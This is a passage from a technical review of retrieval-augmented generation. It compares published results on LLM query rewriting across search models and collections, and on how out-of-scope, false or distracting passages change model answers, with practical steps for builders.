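Kotte argues that the direction of a change matters, since about 95% of rewrites replaced at least one word whether the search got better, worse or stayed the same. One measure of direction is the share of a question's different words that occur somewhere in the relevant documents:

overlap = (question words found in the relevant documents) ÷ (all different words in the question)

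Rewriting lowered this share from 0.564 to 0.550 on the financial questions. On the COVID-19 questions it stayed at about 0.98, so it could not explain the gain there. A second measure is the frequency of the new word in the collection divided by that of the word it replaced. Replacing "2019-nCOV" with "COVID-19" gives a ratio far above 1. On the financial questions, the median ratio was 1.68 where rewriting helped and 1.01 where it hurt.

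The examples support this explanation better than the measures do. On the COVID-19 questions, the median ratio was 2.54 for questions that improved and 1.99 for those that got worse, but it was highest, at 2.81, for those that did not change. A test with different instructions also fits the explanation poorly. When Kotte told the rewriter to copy all technical terms, names, numbers and abbreviations exactly and to add no new conditions, the share of financial questions that got worse fell from 35.3% to 23.6%. Yet the overlap fell by 0.025, more than the 0.014 with the standard instruction. When the instruction was to expand and clarify freely, 42.4% of the questions got worse.

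Further training of the embedding model was less risky. On the financial questions, it raised MPNet's nDCG@10 from 0.500 to 0.507 and BGE's from 0.391 to 0.408. This training requires questions paired with the right documents, which a new system may not have.

### Ten methods and three kinds of search

Kotte tested only rephrasing, and only with embedding search. *A Reproducibility Study of LLM-Based Query Reformulation* (Bigdeli, Incesu and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods on nine collections, including the three above. Nearly all of the methods add keywords, made-up answers, or sentences from a first search to the original question. The study used GPT-4.1 to write the rewrites and tested the same rewrites with three kinds of search.

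With BM25, all ten methods raised the average nDCG@10 over the nine collections, from 0.421 for the original questions to between 0.471 and 0.526. MuGI, which writes five made-up passages and adds them to the question, did best on average. Made-up passages generally did better than lists of keywords, because they bring in more of the words that a relevant document might use.

With SPLADE, every rewriting method lowered the average, from 0.539 to between 0.495 and 0.521. SPLADE is a learned form of keyword search in which a model gives each text a list of weighted words, which can include related words the text does not contain. Since SPLADE already adds related words, as a rewriter would, more words mostly add noise.

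With the embedding model BGE, rewriting raises the published average score from 0.528 to as much as 0.599, but this gain depends on one doubtful figure. That figure is BGE's score of 0.178 for the original questions in DL-HARD, a set of difficult web questions. With those questions, BGE found only 23.1% of the relevant passages in its first 1,000 results, while BM25 found 68.1%. With any of the rewrites, BGE found at least 83%. *Route Me If You Can* (Le, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026), a later study by several of the same authors, reports a BGE average that implies a score of about 0.38 for the original questions in DL-HARD. The ten rewriting methods scored between 0.357 and 0.414, so most of the apparent gain on DL-HARD would vanish.

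The other eight collections give a more reliable picture of what rewriting did for BGE.

| Collection | Original question | Ten methods, lowest to highest | Methods that did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web questions, 2019 | 0.702 | 0.697–0.755 | 8 |
| Web questions, 2020 | 0.677 | 0.642–0.739 | 8 |
| Scientific claims | 0.741 | 0.737–0.761 | 9 |
| Debate arguments | 0.636 | 0.616–0.626 | 0 |
| COVID-19 questions | 0.781 | 0.774–0.806 | 7 |
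| Financial questions | 0.406 | 0.392–0.429 | 6 |
| Wikipedia entries (DBPedia) | 0.407 | 0.325–0.440 | 4 |
| News | 0.442 | 0.433–0.490 | 8 |

Averaged over these eight collections, the ten methods gained only 0.007, and MuGI gained 0.025. A poor choice of method could lower the score by more than a good one raised it. On the Wikipedia entries, for example, one keyword method lowered the score from 0.407 to 0.325.

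With the best rewriting method for each collection, BM25 came close to or beat BGE with the original questions on six of the eight collections. Bigdeli and colleagues suggest that BM25 with good rewriting can replace embedding search, but it stayed far behind on the financial questions (0.269 against 0.406) and the debate arguments (0.412 against 0.636). Picking the best method for each collection after seeing the scores also favours BM25.

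The best method also depends on the model that writes the text. When Bigdeli and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with the smaller GPT-4.1 nano, the ranking of the methods changed so much that they could not distinguish its agreement with the original ranking from chance. A builder therefore can't assume that the method that did best in published tests with one model will be the best with another.

### Strong search models and complex questions

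Killingback and Zamani tested rewriting on their eight kinds of complex question, using the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. The model replaced the question with a direct answer, a document containing an answer, or a full line of reasoning with an answer. The table gives the average nDCG@10 for five of their nine search models.

| Search model | Original question | Answer | Document | Reasoning and answer |
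|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.128 | 0.172 | 0.195 | 0.180 |
| Snowflake Arctic Embed | 0.182 | 0.230 | 0.237 | 0.235 |
| GTE Qwen 1.5B | 0.266 | 0.274 | 0.266 | 0.244 |
| Promptriever | 0.318 | 0.309 | 0.301 | 0.321 |
| GTE Qwen 7B | 0.346 | 0.302 | 0.280 | 0.289 |

Every kind of rewrite helped the weak embedding models and hurt the strongest. Killingback and Zamani suggest that a strong model already has the general knowledge to connect a question with its subject, so the added text mainly introduces irrelevant or wrong details. The rewrites may also differ too much from the questions the model saw in training.

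The effect also depends on the type of question. For mathematical problems that call for a theorem, searching with the made-up answer raised even the strongest model's score from 0.374 to 0.427, and BM25's from 0.021 to 0.315. A model that solves the problem will probably name the theorem, which the problem doesn't mention. For films that users only half remembered, the same method lowered the strongest model's score from 0.253 to 0.114. The rewriter has to guess the film, and a wrong guess probably steers the search toward that film instead of one that fits the user's description.

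### Replacing the question or adding to it

The studies seem to disagree about financial questions. With the same embedding model, BGE, Kotte found a loss of 8.7%, while six of Bigdeli and colleagues' ten methods produced a gain. In *Is Agentic RAG worth it?*, Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues (2026) found a small loss on the same questions using made-up answers (HyDE) and an OpenAI embedding model. The results most likely differ because Kotte's rewrites and Ferrazzi and colleagues' made-up answers replaced the question, while nearly all of Bigdeli and colleagues' methods kept it and added to it. For example, if "transfer" stays in the search text beside "rollover", the search can still match passages that use "transfer".

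*UiS-IAI@LiveRAG* (Łajewska, Kostric and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on 301 questions from TREC RAG 2024, a public test of RAG systems. A language model answered each question without any documents, then wrote new queries about different aspects of its answer. To keep the original question, the program put a copy of it before each new query and joined everything into one search text.

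| Search text | Recall@500 |
|---|---|
| Original question | 0.320 |
| One rewrite | 0.217 |
| Three rewrites | 0.325 |
| Ten rewrites | 0.357 |
| Original and one rewrite | 0.343 |
| Original and three rewrites | 0.397 |
| Original and five rewrites | 0.400 |
| Original and ten rewrites | 0.398 |

A single rewrite lost about a third of the relevant passages that the original question found, but it became useful when used alongside the original. Using more than three rewrites added almost nothing. Łajewska and colleagues also found that their first rewriting strategy worked for questions about single facts but did poorly on open-ended ones. They then used the rewrites only for the search and gave the reranker and the answering model the original question.

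The studies' results may also differ partly because GPT-4.1 is a much stronger rewriter than Ministral 8B, although Kotte's check with GPT-4o-mini suggests that a different rewriter would not remove the loss. The set-ups also differ in ways unrelated to rewriting, since BGE scored 0.672 on the COVID-19 questions in Kotte's test and 0.781 in Bigdeli and colleagues' before any rewriting. This gap is several times larger than the effect of rewriting on BGE in either study, so a builder can't combine a baseline from one paper with a gain from another.

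Searching with the original question as well as a rewrite doesn't always protect the right passage. Suppose the system merges the two result lists by reciprocal rank fusion, which gives a passage 1 ÷ (60 + rank) for each list it appears in. If the right passage comes first for the question but does not appear for the rewrite, it scores 1 ÷ 61 = 0.0164. A wrong passage that comes 60th in both lists scores 2 ÷ 120 = 0.0167 and ranks above it. With lists of 100 passages, dozens of mediocre results could rank above the right one. The program can prevent this by always passing the first few results of the original search to the reranker.

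### Whether the gains reach the answer

Finding more relevant passages helps only if they reach the answering model. *Scaling Retrieval Augmented Generation with RAG Fusion* (2026) describes a company system that searched with several versions of each question and merged the results. All the configurations found more of the relevant material in the first search. But the gains often disappeared after a reranker reordered the results and the program kept only the top few, because the reranker could not consistently move the extra relevant passages into that group.

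Ferrazzi and colleagues saw the opposite on a small scale. Without a reranker, made-up answers lowered the nDCG@10 of their embedding search on financial questions and on a forum about English grammar. With a reranker choosing from 20 candidates, they raised it from 49 to 51 on the financial questions and from 47 to 48 on the forum, on a scale of 100. Because the results differ with and without the reranker, a builder has to measure rewriting with the reranker that the finished system will use.

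A better ranking does not always produce a better answer. In *Can QPP Choose the Right Query Variant?*, Arabzadeh, Drozdov and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write 30 rewrites for each of 56 questions from TREC RAG 2024. For each rewrite, they gave the first five results to a language model and scored its answer by how many of the essential facts it contained. With embedding search, the original questions had a ranking score (nDCG@5) of 0.557 and an answer score of 0.328. Choosing the rewrite with the best nDCG@5 for each question raised the ranking score to 0.723 but the answer score only to 0.354.

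A much cruder rule, which chose the rewrite containing the rarest word without running any search, produced better answers. The answer score rose to 0.386, although nDCG@5 fell to 0.532. With BM25, the same rule raised the answer score from 0.227 to 0.377. If the answering model received the rewrite as its question, some of this gain may come from the model's own knowledge, since many of the rewrites include made-up answers. The rule is also risky for exact facts. In the earlier example of 118 wage passages, "$10.00" was rarer than "2015", so the rule would choose the rewrite with the wrong rate.

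### Choosing which questions to rewrite

Rewriting helps some questions and harms others, so a system that could tell them apart in advance could rewrite only the ones that benefit. Kotte trained a simple predictor on three features: the change in word overlap, the share of new words and the change in length. The predictor used information a real system would not have, because calculating the overlap requires knowing the right documents.

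The predictor's AUC was 0.593 on the financial questions. This is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen harmful rewrite as riskier than a randomly chosen harmless one, and guessing would give 0.5. The table shows the average nDCG@10 of various policies over the three collections, using the standard MPNet.

| Policy | Average nDCG@10 |
|---|---|
| Never rewrite | 0.556 |
| Always rewrite | 0.554 |
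| Rewrite when the predictor sees little risk | 0.563 |
| Rewrite only the COVID-19 questions | 0.572 |
| Always make the better choice, with hindsight | 0.604 |

The gain from the predictor was too small to distinguish from chance. A single decision for each collection did better, although Kotte made that decision after seeing the results.

Le and colleagues ran a larger test on 3,757 questions, searching with the original wording and ten rewrites of each. With BM25, choosing among these for each question improved results. On the three sets of web questions, the original questions scored 0.424, the best single method 0.559, and the best selector 0.588. That selector used a language model to grade the results of all eleven searches, so it saved no searches and needed extra computation for the grading. For 19% of the questions, its results were still worse than those from the original wording.

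With BGE, no selector beat the best single method, which gained only about 0.015 over the original questions. Some selectors scored so low that the test may have been faulty, but even the selectors with plausible scores fell short. A perfect selector would have raised BGE's score from 0.586 to 0.689 on the web questions, but part of that gain is luck, because the best of eleven results, chosen with hindsight, will look good even if the differences between them are random.

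*Your Dense Retriever is Secretly an Expeditious Reasoner* (2025) has the more modest aim of saving time. Its router sends only some questions to a language model for rewriting. For the others, a component that needs less computation adjusts the question's embedding directly to imitate the effect of rewriting. This matched or beat the results of rewriting every question with a language model, with much less computation. It does not show that rewriting beats using the original question.

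An agent can also decide whether and how to rewrite a query. Ferrazzi and colleagues compared such an agent with a pipeline that always searches with a made-up answer. The table gives nDCG@10 on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Collection | Original question | Always a made-up answer | Agent decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial questions | 45.3 | 43.5 | 43.2 |
| General questions (Natural Questions) | 43.7 | 43.9 | 51.7 |
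| Claims to check against Wikipedia (FEVER) | 66.2 | 81.1 | 83.1 |
| English grammar forum | 45.8 | 42.8 | 44.3 |

Ferrazzi and colleagues conclude that rewriting is generally useful and works best when the agent decides. The averages support this, at 50.3 for the original questions, 52.8 for the fixed method and 55.6 for the agent. But the fixed method's gain depends on the Wikipedia claims, and without them it averages 1.5 points less than the original questions. The rewriter is also most likely to have already learned the answers to Wikipedia claims, an effect Yoon and colleagues called knowledge leakage. On the two specialised collections, which are closer to a company's own documents, both kinds of rewriting made the search worse.

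Averaged over the collections, the whole agent system also read 3.3 times as many tokens as the fixed pipeline, wrote 1.9 times as many and took 1.5 times as long. It repeated a search in about 10% of cases, and about half the documents it then found were the same as before.

### A procedure for deciding

Because the results vary so much with the collection and the search model, the original question should be the default, and rewriting should have to prove its worth on the builder's own data:

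1. **Measure the search without rewriting.** Use real questions from users, with the right passages marked, and run the same reranker and the same number of final passages as the finished system. A few hundred questions are better than fifty. In Kotte's tests with MPNet, the margin of error was about 0.047 with 50 questions, 0.019 with 300 and 0.015 with 648, and many of the gains above are smaller than 0.03.
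2. **Complete follow-up questions.** Zheng and colleagues' results, reported in the previous section, show how much this helps. The tests in this section mostly used questions that were complete already, so they give no reason to skip this step.
3. **Keep the original question in every search.** Add one to three rewrites to it, and reserve some places among the candidates for its own first results. The reranker and the answering model should receive the original question, or its completed form if it was a follow-up.
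4. **Protect names, dates and numbers.** Tell the rewriter to copy them and all technical terms exactly. The automatic check from the previous section, which rejects rewrites that drop such a detail, should also reject any that add a year, place or figure that neither the question nor the conversation contains. An approved list of synonyms can allow useful changes such as "COVID-19" for "2019-nCOV". Made-up answers usually fail this check, so they need a separate test, and the builder should avoid them if the documents are private or the questions ask for exact figures.
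5. **Compare the results question by question.** Count how many questions got better and how many got worse, and read the ones that lost the most. Separate the questions about exact dates and amounts from the rest, because a gain on general questions can hide a loss on these. Then check the answers as well as the rankings.
6. **Decide for a whole collection or type of question.** Choosing question by question has not worked reliably with embedding search. If the gain is within the margin of error, leave rewriting out, since it took almost half of the total time in Ferrazzi and colleagues' fixed pipeline.

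The builder should repeat the comparison after changing the embedding model, the rewriter or a large part of the documents. A rewriter that improved retrieval with a weak embedding model may worsen it with a stronger one.

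## What a wrong passage does to the answer

Some wrong passages reach the model no matter how carefully a builder tunes the search. The harm they do depends on what is wrong with them and what else is in the prompt. An experiment from October 2026 measured this by giving models two kinds of wrong passage that lead to the same wrong answer.

### The MisleadQA test

*MisleadQA*, by Wang and colleagues, is the source of the minimum-wage example and has 959 multiple-choice questions. Of these, 400 are about minimum wages in US states, and 367 are about other facts that vary with time or place, such as who was prime minister of India on a given date. The other 192 are about different things with the same name, such as two Ohio townships named Adams Township.

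Each question comes with three short passages. For Nebraska's minimum wage on 1 January 1997, they contain the following:

| Passage | Date in it | Rate in it |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 January 1997 | $4.25 |
| Out-of-scope | 1 January 1998 | $5.15 |
| False | 1 January 1997 | $5.15 |

The model chooses between $4.25, $5.15, two rates from other years and "Insufficient information". Both wrong passages point to $5.15, which the researchers call the lure. The question, options and lure stay the same, so any difference in the results must come from the passages.

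Wang and colleagues tested six publicly downloadable models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Each model answered every question with no passage, with each passage alone, and with the right passage before or after each wrong one. They then looked only at the questions each model had answered correctly with no passage, between 388 and 512 per model. If a model gets one of these wrong after reading a passage, the passage is the likely cause. The table gives the percentage of these questions on which the model switched to the lure.

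| Model | Out-of-scope alone | False alone | Out-of-scope and right | False and right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18.3 | 63.7 | 0.9 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.4 | 70.9 | 0.7 | 26.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.6 | 85.4 | 0.8 | 27.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.1 | 77.8 | 0.1 | 18.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 16.4 | 77.9 | 0.6 | 20.9 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 72.8 | 76.7 | 2.4 | 18.7 |
| Average | 29.3 | 75.4 | 0.9 | 21.0 |

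An out-of-scope passage on its own misled the models on an average of 29.3% of the questions they could answer without help. Without OLMo-2, the average for the other five models was 20.6%. A false passage on its own misled the six models on an average of 75.4% of these questions. The larger Qwen3 models followed the false passage more often than the smallest Qwen3 model did.

Some of these switches did not replace real knowledge, because with five options a model can pick the right one by luck and then drop it after reading a passage. To check this, Wang and colleagues reordered the options in 200 questions and kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in all three orders. The out-of-scope passage then misled the models on about 18% of questions instead of 28%, and the false passage on 58% instead of 71%.

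But the rates could be higher for a company's private documents, because a model that doesn't know the answer has nothing to check a wrong passage against.

The kind of mismatch also matters. With the out-of-scope passage alone, the models chose the lure on 7.6% of the general questions about places but on 73.6% of the questions about things with the same name. For example, one same-name question asks for the population of the Adams Township in Clinton County. The correct answer is 2,091, but the out-of-scope passage gives 790, the population of the Adams Township in Coshocton County. The two groups of questions also differ in their sources and wording, so the shared names may not explain the whole gap.

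### What the right passage repairs

Adding the right passage almost removed the effect of the out-of-scope one. The lure rate fell to 0.9%, and the models chose the right answer on 98.8% of questions.

The false passage, which contradicts the right one, still misled the models on 21.0% of questions. They chose the lure on 3.9% of questions when the right passage came first and on 38.1% when the false one did. With an out-of-scope passage instead of a false one, the figures were 0.5% and 1.4%.

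In this test the passages came after the question and the options, so Wang and colleagues could not separate the effect of being the first passage from the effect of being nearest to the question. An older study, *The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2024), put the question at the end of the prompt, after the passages. It placed the right passage among 18 others that resembled the question but lacked the answer. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 answered 38% of questions correctly when the right passage came last, 23% when it came first and 18% when it was in the middle.

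Both results fit a rule that the passage nearest the question influences the answer most, but two tests with different models and tasks can't establish it. If a builder's prompt lists the passages by rank and ends with the question, the best passage comes first, which is the second-worst position. Reversing the list is easy, and the builder can test both orders.

### Whether the models noticed the wrong date

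Every out-of-scope passage in MisleadQA names its own date, place or subject, so a model could in principle rule it out. Wang and colleagues tested whether models did this by asking them, in a separate request, whether a passage applied to the question. On 200 questions, the models accepted every correct passage and 96% of the false ones, which do have the right scope. But they recognised only 62.4% of the out-of-scope passages as not applicable.

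Recognising that a passage was out of scope helped, but models still sometimes chose the lure. On questions they knew, they chose it 66.1% of the time when they had judged an out-of-scope passage applicable, and 20.3% of the time when they had correctly judged it not applicable. The judgment and the answer came from separate requests, so a model may not have made the same check while answering.

These results suggest a safeguard that Wang and colleagues did not test. A program could first ask the model whether each passage applies, then delete those it judges not applicable. In this test, that would have removed more than 60% of the out-of-scope passages and none of the right ones. Real passages are longer and often leave out their date, so the check would probably work less well on them. It would also not remove false passages.

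### An instruction to use only what applies

Many builders tell the model to answer only from the passages. Wang and colleagues repeated their test with a strict version of this instruction, which told the models to use only passages that apply to the question, not to correct them from outside knowledge, and to abstain if the applicable passages were missing or in conflict. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the models gave the response the instruction called for.

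| Passages in the prompt | Response called for | Without the instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope | Abstain | 12.2 | 77.9 |
| False | Follow the passage | 75.4 | 69.4 |
| Right | Right answer | 98.7 | 91.3 |
| Right and out-of-scope | Right answer | 98.8 | 93.8 |
| Right and false | Abstain | 1.7 | 44.5 |

With the out-of-scope passage alone, the instruction cut the rate of lures from 29.3% to 15.1%. But right answers fell from 56.8% to 7.0%, because the models abstained where they had answered from training. An operator who wants grounded answers may accept this, since no passage supported those right answers.

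The losses in the third and fourth rows are harder to justify. When the prompt held the right passage and an out-of-scope one, the models chose the lure on only 0.9% of questions without the instruction. The instruction could therefore prevent very few of these errors, yet it lowered accuracy by five points. Builders have to weigh such losses against the errors a refusal policy prevents, and they will miss the losses if they count only errors. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend reporting right answers, misled answers and abstentions together.

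### Earlier tests of false passages

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) had already measured how often models give up a right answer for a false one. They collected 1,294 questions on drug doses, Olympic records, news, dates, names and places, each with a document that contains the answer. They then changed the answer in the document, sometimes slightly and sometimes absurdly, and let the models answer in their own words. The table covers the cases where the model answered correctly without the document and the document was wrong.

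| Model | Followed the document (%) | Kept its own answer (%) | Gave another answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3 | 58.5 | 10.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1 | 43.6 | 16.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0 | 38.8 | 12.2 |
| Llama 3 | 52.9 | 20.8 | 26.3 |
| GPT-4o | 60.8 | 32.7 | 6.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6 | 23.7 | 13.7 |

The paper's summary gives a rate of over 60%, but that holds only for the two OpenAI models. Claude Opus followed the false document half as often as GPT-4o. When the document was right and the model's own answer was wrong, Claude Opus adopted the document's answer about as often as GPT-4o (90.1% against 90.3%), so its lower rate with false documents was not simply a general tendency to keep its own answer.

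Plausible errors misled models most often, and models adopted a false value less often the further it was from their own answer. For example, GPT-4o's own answer for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation was 20 mg, while the correct figure is 30 mg. When the document gave 45 mg, the model answered 45 mg, but when the document gave 300 mg, it answered 20 mg. Models also adopted a document's value more often when they had assigned a low probability to their own answer.

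The models in MisleadQA followed false passages more often than most models in ClashEval, and one reason may be that MisleadQA's false values are plausible. They are real values from another year, place or namesake. A minimum wage of $10.00, for example, is believable even when the right one is $9.00. Outdated figures in a company's store are just as plausible.

A system usually retrieves several passages, and only some of them may be false. Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, gave GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B three passages per question and varied how many were false. The 100 questions came from TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions. The table shows the percentage of questions that the models got wrong with the passages, out of those they had answered correctly without them.

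| False passages out of three | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.8 | 41.7 |
| 1 | 41.9 | 47.9 |
| 2 | 45.9 | 58.3 |
| 3 | 56.8 | 56.3 |

Surprisingly, even with no false passage (the first row), the models lost about two in five of the answers they had known. The supposedly correct passages came from an automatic search of Wikipedia, and nobody checked that each one contained the answer, so many may have been off-topic. Replacing all three with false ones raised the loss by only 19 percentage points for GPT-4o and 15 for Llama. GPT-4o had known only 74 answers and Llama about 50, so one question moves these figures by one or two points, and the small differences between rows could be chance.

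Yigit-Sert also graded how confidently the models worded their mistakes, on a scale from 0 (hedged) to 2 (definite). Wrong answers given after three false passages scored 1.6 points higher on average than wrong answers given after the correct passages, so a user would get little warning from the tone.

These tests don't show how the strongest models of 2026 would do. Wang and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to check their questions but did not test them, and they ran Qwen3 with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. The newest proprietary model in the two other tests, GPT-4o, dates from 2024. Better models will probably notice more out-of-scope passages, but they still can't tell that a passage is false just by reading it carefully.

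### Why random text once seemed to help

Cuconasu and colleagues reported that passages unrelated to the question could even improve a model's answers. They gave four small models questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches, along with the passage containing the answer. In front of that passage they added other Wikipedia passages, which were either the highest-ranked search results that lacked the answer or random passages. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 2, in per cent.

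| Passages added | Similar, without the answer | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.4 | 56.4 |
| 1 | 42.8 | 48.6 |
| 4 | 38.0 | 52.2 |
| 14 | 41.2 | 58.6 |
| 18 | 37.8 | 55.9 |

Adding a single similar but wrong passage lowered Llama 2's accuracy by almost 14 points. Random passages did less harm, and with 14 of them the model did slightly better than with the right passage alone. The best-known figure, a gain of 35%, comes from a different set-up in which the right passage was not always included. There, Llama 2 answered 18.7% of questions correctly with four search results and 25.3% after the researchers added 15 random passages. Adding Reddit posts or strings of random words also raised accuracy. Cuconasu and colleagues suggested that random text keeps the model from focusing too narrowly on a few words, but they left a full explanation to later research.

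In *The Powerless Noise*, Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment and got the same results, then traced the gain to how the original test collected answers. The instruction told the models to answer in at most five tokens, the program cut every answer off after 15, and the prompt lacked the chat format these models were trained on.

Given only the right passage, Llama 3 scored 14.6%, because 73.6% of its outputs contained placeholder text, such as a blank followed by a copy of the instruction about length. With 12 random passages added, it scored 68.7%. The added text changed the form of the output, which made the model appear to understand the right passage better.

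Mazuryk and colleagues then used the proper chat format, allowed 100 tokens, and edited the instruction to remove the length limit and the option to abstain. The table shows accuracy, in per cent, before and after these changes.

| Model | Original prompt, right passage only | Original prompt, 14 random added | New prompt, right passage only | New prompt, 14 random added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 60.9 | 61.0 | 81.3 | 78.9 |
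| Llama 3 | 14.6 | 67.9 | 87.0 | 85.1 |
| Mistral | 75.9 | 72.4 | 85.7 | 84.4 |
| Falcon3 | 71.3 | 68.6 | 85.7 | 83.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | 59.6 | 52.3 | 87.1 | 86.8 |

With the new prompt, random text no longer helped any model, and it lowered accuracy by at most 2.6 points. Changing the prompt affected accuracy far more than adding random text did. A second wording, which asked for short answers and allowed the model to say it was unsure, lowered accuracy for every model. Qwen2.5's accuracy fell from 87.1% to 76.1% when it was given the right passage. With this second prompt, random text raised Qwen2.5's accuracy by about two points, the only gain that remained.

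So a builder should not add random text to a prompt. Later work with better prompts does, however, confirm the finding that similar passages do harm.

### Passages that resemble an answer

Much of the literature calls a passage irrelevant whether it resembles the query or was chosen at random, which explains a good part of the apparent disagreement about irrelevant text. The irrelevant passages that a vector search returns nearly always resemble the query.

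Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, replaced the division into two kinds with a scale. They gave a model a question and one irrelevant passage and told it to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage did not contain the answer. The distracting effect is

DE = 1 − (probability that the model replies "NO-RESPONSE")

The model can still recognize that the answer is missing from a passage with a DE near 0, but it almost always answers when the DE is near 1.

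Seven models then answered questions from Natural Questions with the right passage and one distracting passage together. A weak distractor, with a DE below 0.2, lowered accuracy by between 0.5 points (Llama-3.1-8B) and 5.4 points (Qwen-2.5-3B). A hard one, with a DE above 0.8, lowered it by between 5.9 points (Llama-3.3-70B, from 81.1% to 75.2%) and 11.5 points (Qwen-2.5-3B).

In one of their examples, the question was which film has the song "On the Road Again", and the right passage named *Honeysuckle Rose*. The distracting passage reported that many people wrongly believe the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Falcon-3-3B was given both passages and answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*, even though the passage described that belief as wrong. A stored page of corrected myths, or a notice that an old rate no longer applies, could mislead a small model in the same way.

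The search ranked the most distracting irrelevant passages highest, and after reranking, the irrelevant passages in the top positions were even more distracting. An irrelevant passage that both the search and the reranker rank highly is likely to mislead the answering model too. A better search therefore returns fewer wrong passages, but those that remain are more likely to mislead the model. The seven models also tended to be distracted by the same passages, so changing the answering model may not help much.

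Training can make a model more robust to wrong passages. Amiraz and colleagues trained two Llama models on 800 questions, half with a right passage among four hard distractors and half with distractors only. When the passages lacked the answer, Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, rose from 38.0% to 54.1% because it relied on what it had learned. Training on ordinary search results did not produce that gain for this model. When the right passage was present, the larger Llama-3.1-8B was slightly less accurate, scoring 59.8% on Natural Questions compared with 63.2% after training on reranked search results. Relying on learned knowledge is a mixed benefit for a system that has to ground its answers, because those answers don't come from the passages.

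### How many passages to supply

Each added passage raises the chance that the prompt contains the right one, but it may also mislead the model. In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), retrieval found the right text for 72.6% of questions with two passages and 83.4% with five, but answer quality was highest with three.

The best number of passages depends on the search method. *A Unified Model and Document Representation for On-Device Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compared three methods. With the paper's own embedding model, answers were best with one or two passages, and with ColBERT, a multi-vector model, about three. With BM25, the weakest of the three, answers kept improving up to five passages. Extra passages help when the first result often lacks the answer, but they only dilute the relevant text when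 the first result usually contains it.

Questions that need several facts complicate this. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) tested 50 such questions on a collection of 609 articles. All three models gave correct, properly cited answers most often when they received only four passages. But the first four passages contained every necessary fact for just 14% of the questions, so even this best result was poor. When the models received all the right articles plus 20 others, their share of correct answers was 22 to 44 percentage points higher than with ten search results, so they could handle a good deal of irrelevant text as long as the evidence was complete.

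Other results show almost no effect from retrieving more passages. In *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026), going from 5 to 50 passages changed ROUGE-L scores for open-ended medical answers by less than 0.2 points. ROUGE-L measures how much wording an answer shares with a reference answer, so a wrong dose would hardly change the score.

Adding more passages can also make a model less likely to follow a false one. When Wu and colleagues added four more documents to each question for GPT-4o and Claude Opus, the models followed the false document less often, but their overall accuracy fell and they gave more answers that matched neither the document nor their own knowledge.

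A builder can start with three to five passages, then vary the number and measure the quality of the answers. Recall alone can't show which number is best, because retrieving more passages never lowers it.

### Small models and the right passage

A model can give a wrong answer even when it has the right passage. Pandey (2026) tested this in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* with models of 360 million to 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop or phone. The questions came from Natural Questions and from HotpotQA, where each question needs facts from more than one document. In the main test, the first passage in the prompt always contained the answer.

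The largest model in that test, Qwen2.5-7B, answered 18.5% of the questions correctly without passages and about 23% with them. With passages, it correctly answered only 14.6% of the questions it had missed without them, and it got wrong 41.6% of those it had answered correctly. When given ordinary search results instead, it lost more correct answers than it gained. SmolLM2, the smallest model, got nothing right with any passages.

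Telling Qwen2.5-3B it could ignore unhelpful passages made almost no difference. It scored 12.5% with that instruction, 12.0% when told to use the passages, and 19.5% with no passages. When Qwen2.5-7B failed despite having the answer in its prompt, 61% of its outputs had no meaningful overlap with the passage, and in 24% it declined to answer.

These figures are hard to square with other results for the same model. With the passage that annotators had marked as answering the question, Qwen2.5-7B scored 82.4% in Amiraz and colleagues' test and 87.1% in Mazuryk and colleagues'. Three differences probably explain most of the gap:

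- Pandey picked passages that contain the words of the answer. If the answer is "1912", a passage about something else that happened in 1912 would qualify, although it does not answer the question.
- Pandey counted an answer only if it matched the reference exactly, while the other two tests accepted any output that contained it. Counting partial matches and wordy but correct answers would have raised the 14.6% to about 21%.
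- The other two tests used no HotpotQA questions, for which one passage is often not enough.

The lost answers are the more worrying part of Pandey's result, and they agree with Yigit-Sert's finding for unchecked passages. A passage that merely looks relevant can make the model lose an answer it already had.

Even with the improved prompt and only the right passage, the five models in Mazuryk and colleagues' study failed on 13% to 19% of questions. Some of these failures come from the scoring, since "Roosevelt" counts as wrong if the reference answer is "President Roosevelt". A builder who uses a small model should first test it with passages chosen by hand, because better search will not help if it fails on those.

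### What happens inside the model

All of these experiments compare answers with and without a passage. Researchers can also look inside a model to see how irrelevant text interferes. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues did this for several open models with about 7 billion parameters in *The Intrusion Pathway* (November 2026).

Most language models process text in layers, each with several attention heads. When the model writes the next word, each head gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The head then adds information from those tokens, in proportion to their weights, to the model's working state. The model uses the final state to calculate a score for every possible next word.

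Kukreja and colleagues use the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is" as an example and measure how text in front of it changes the score of "Berlin".

| Text in front | Change in the score of "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 |
| "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 |
| "Calculator." | −0.2 |
| "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
| "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | −2.3 |
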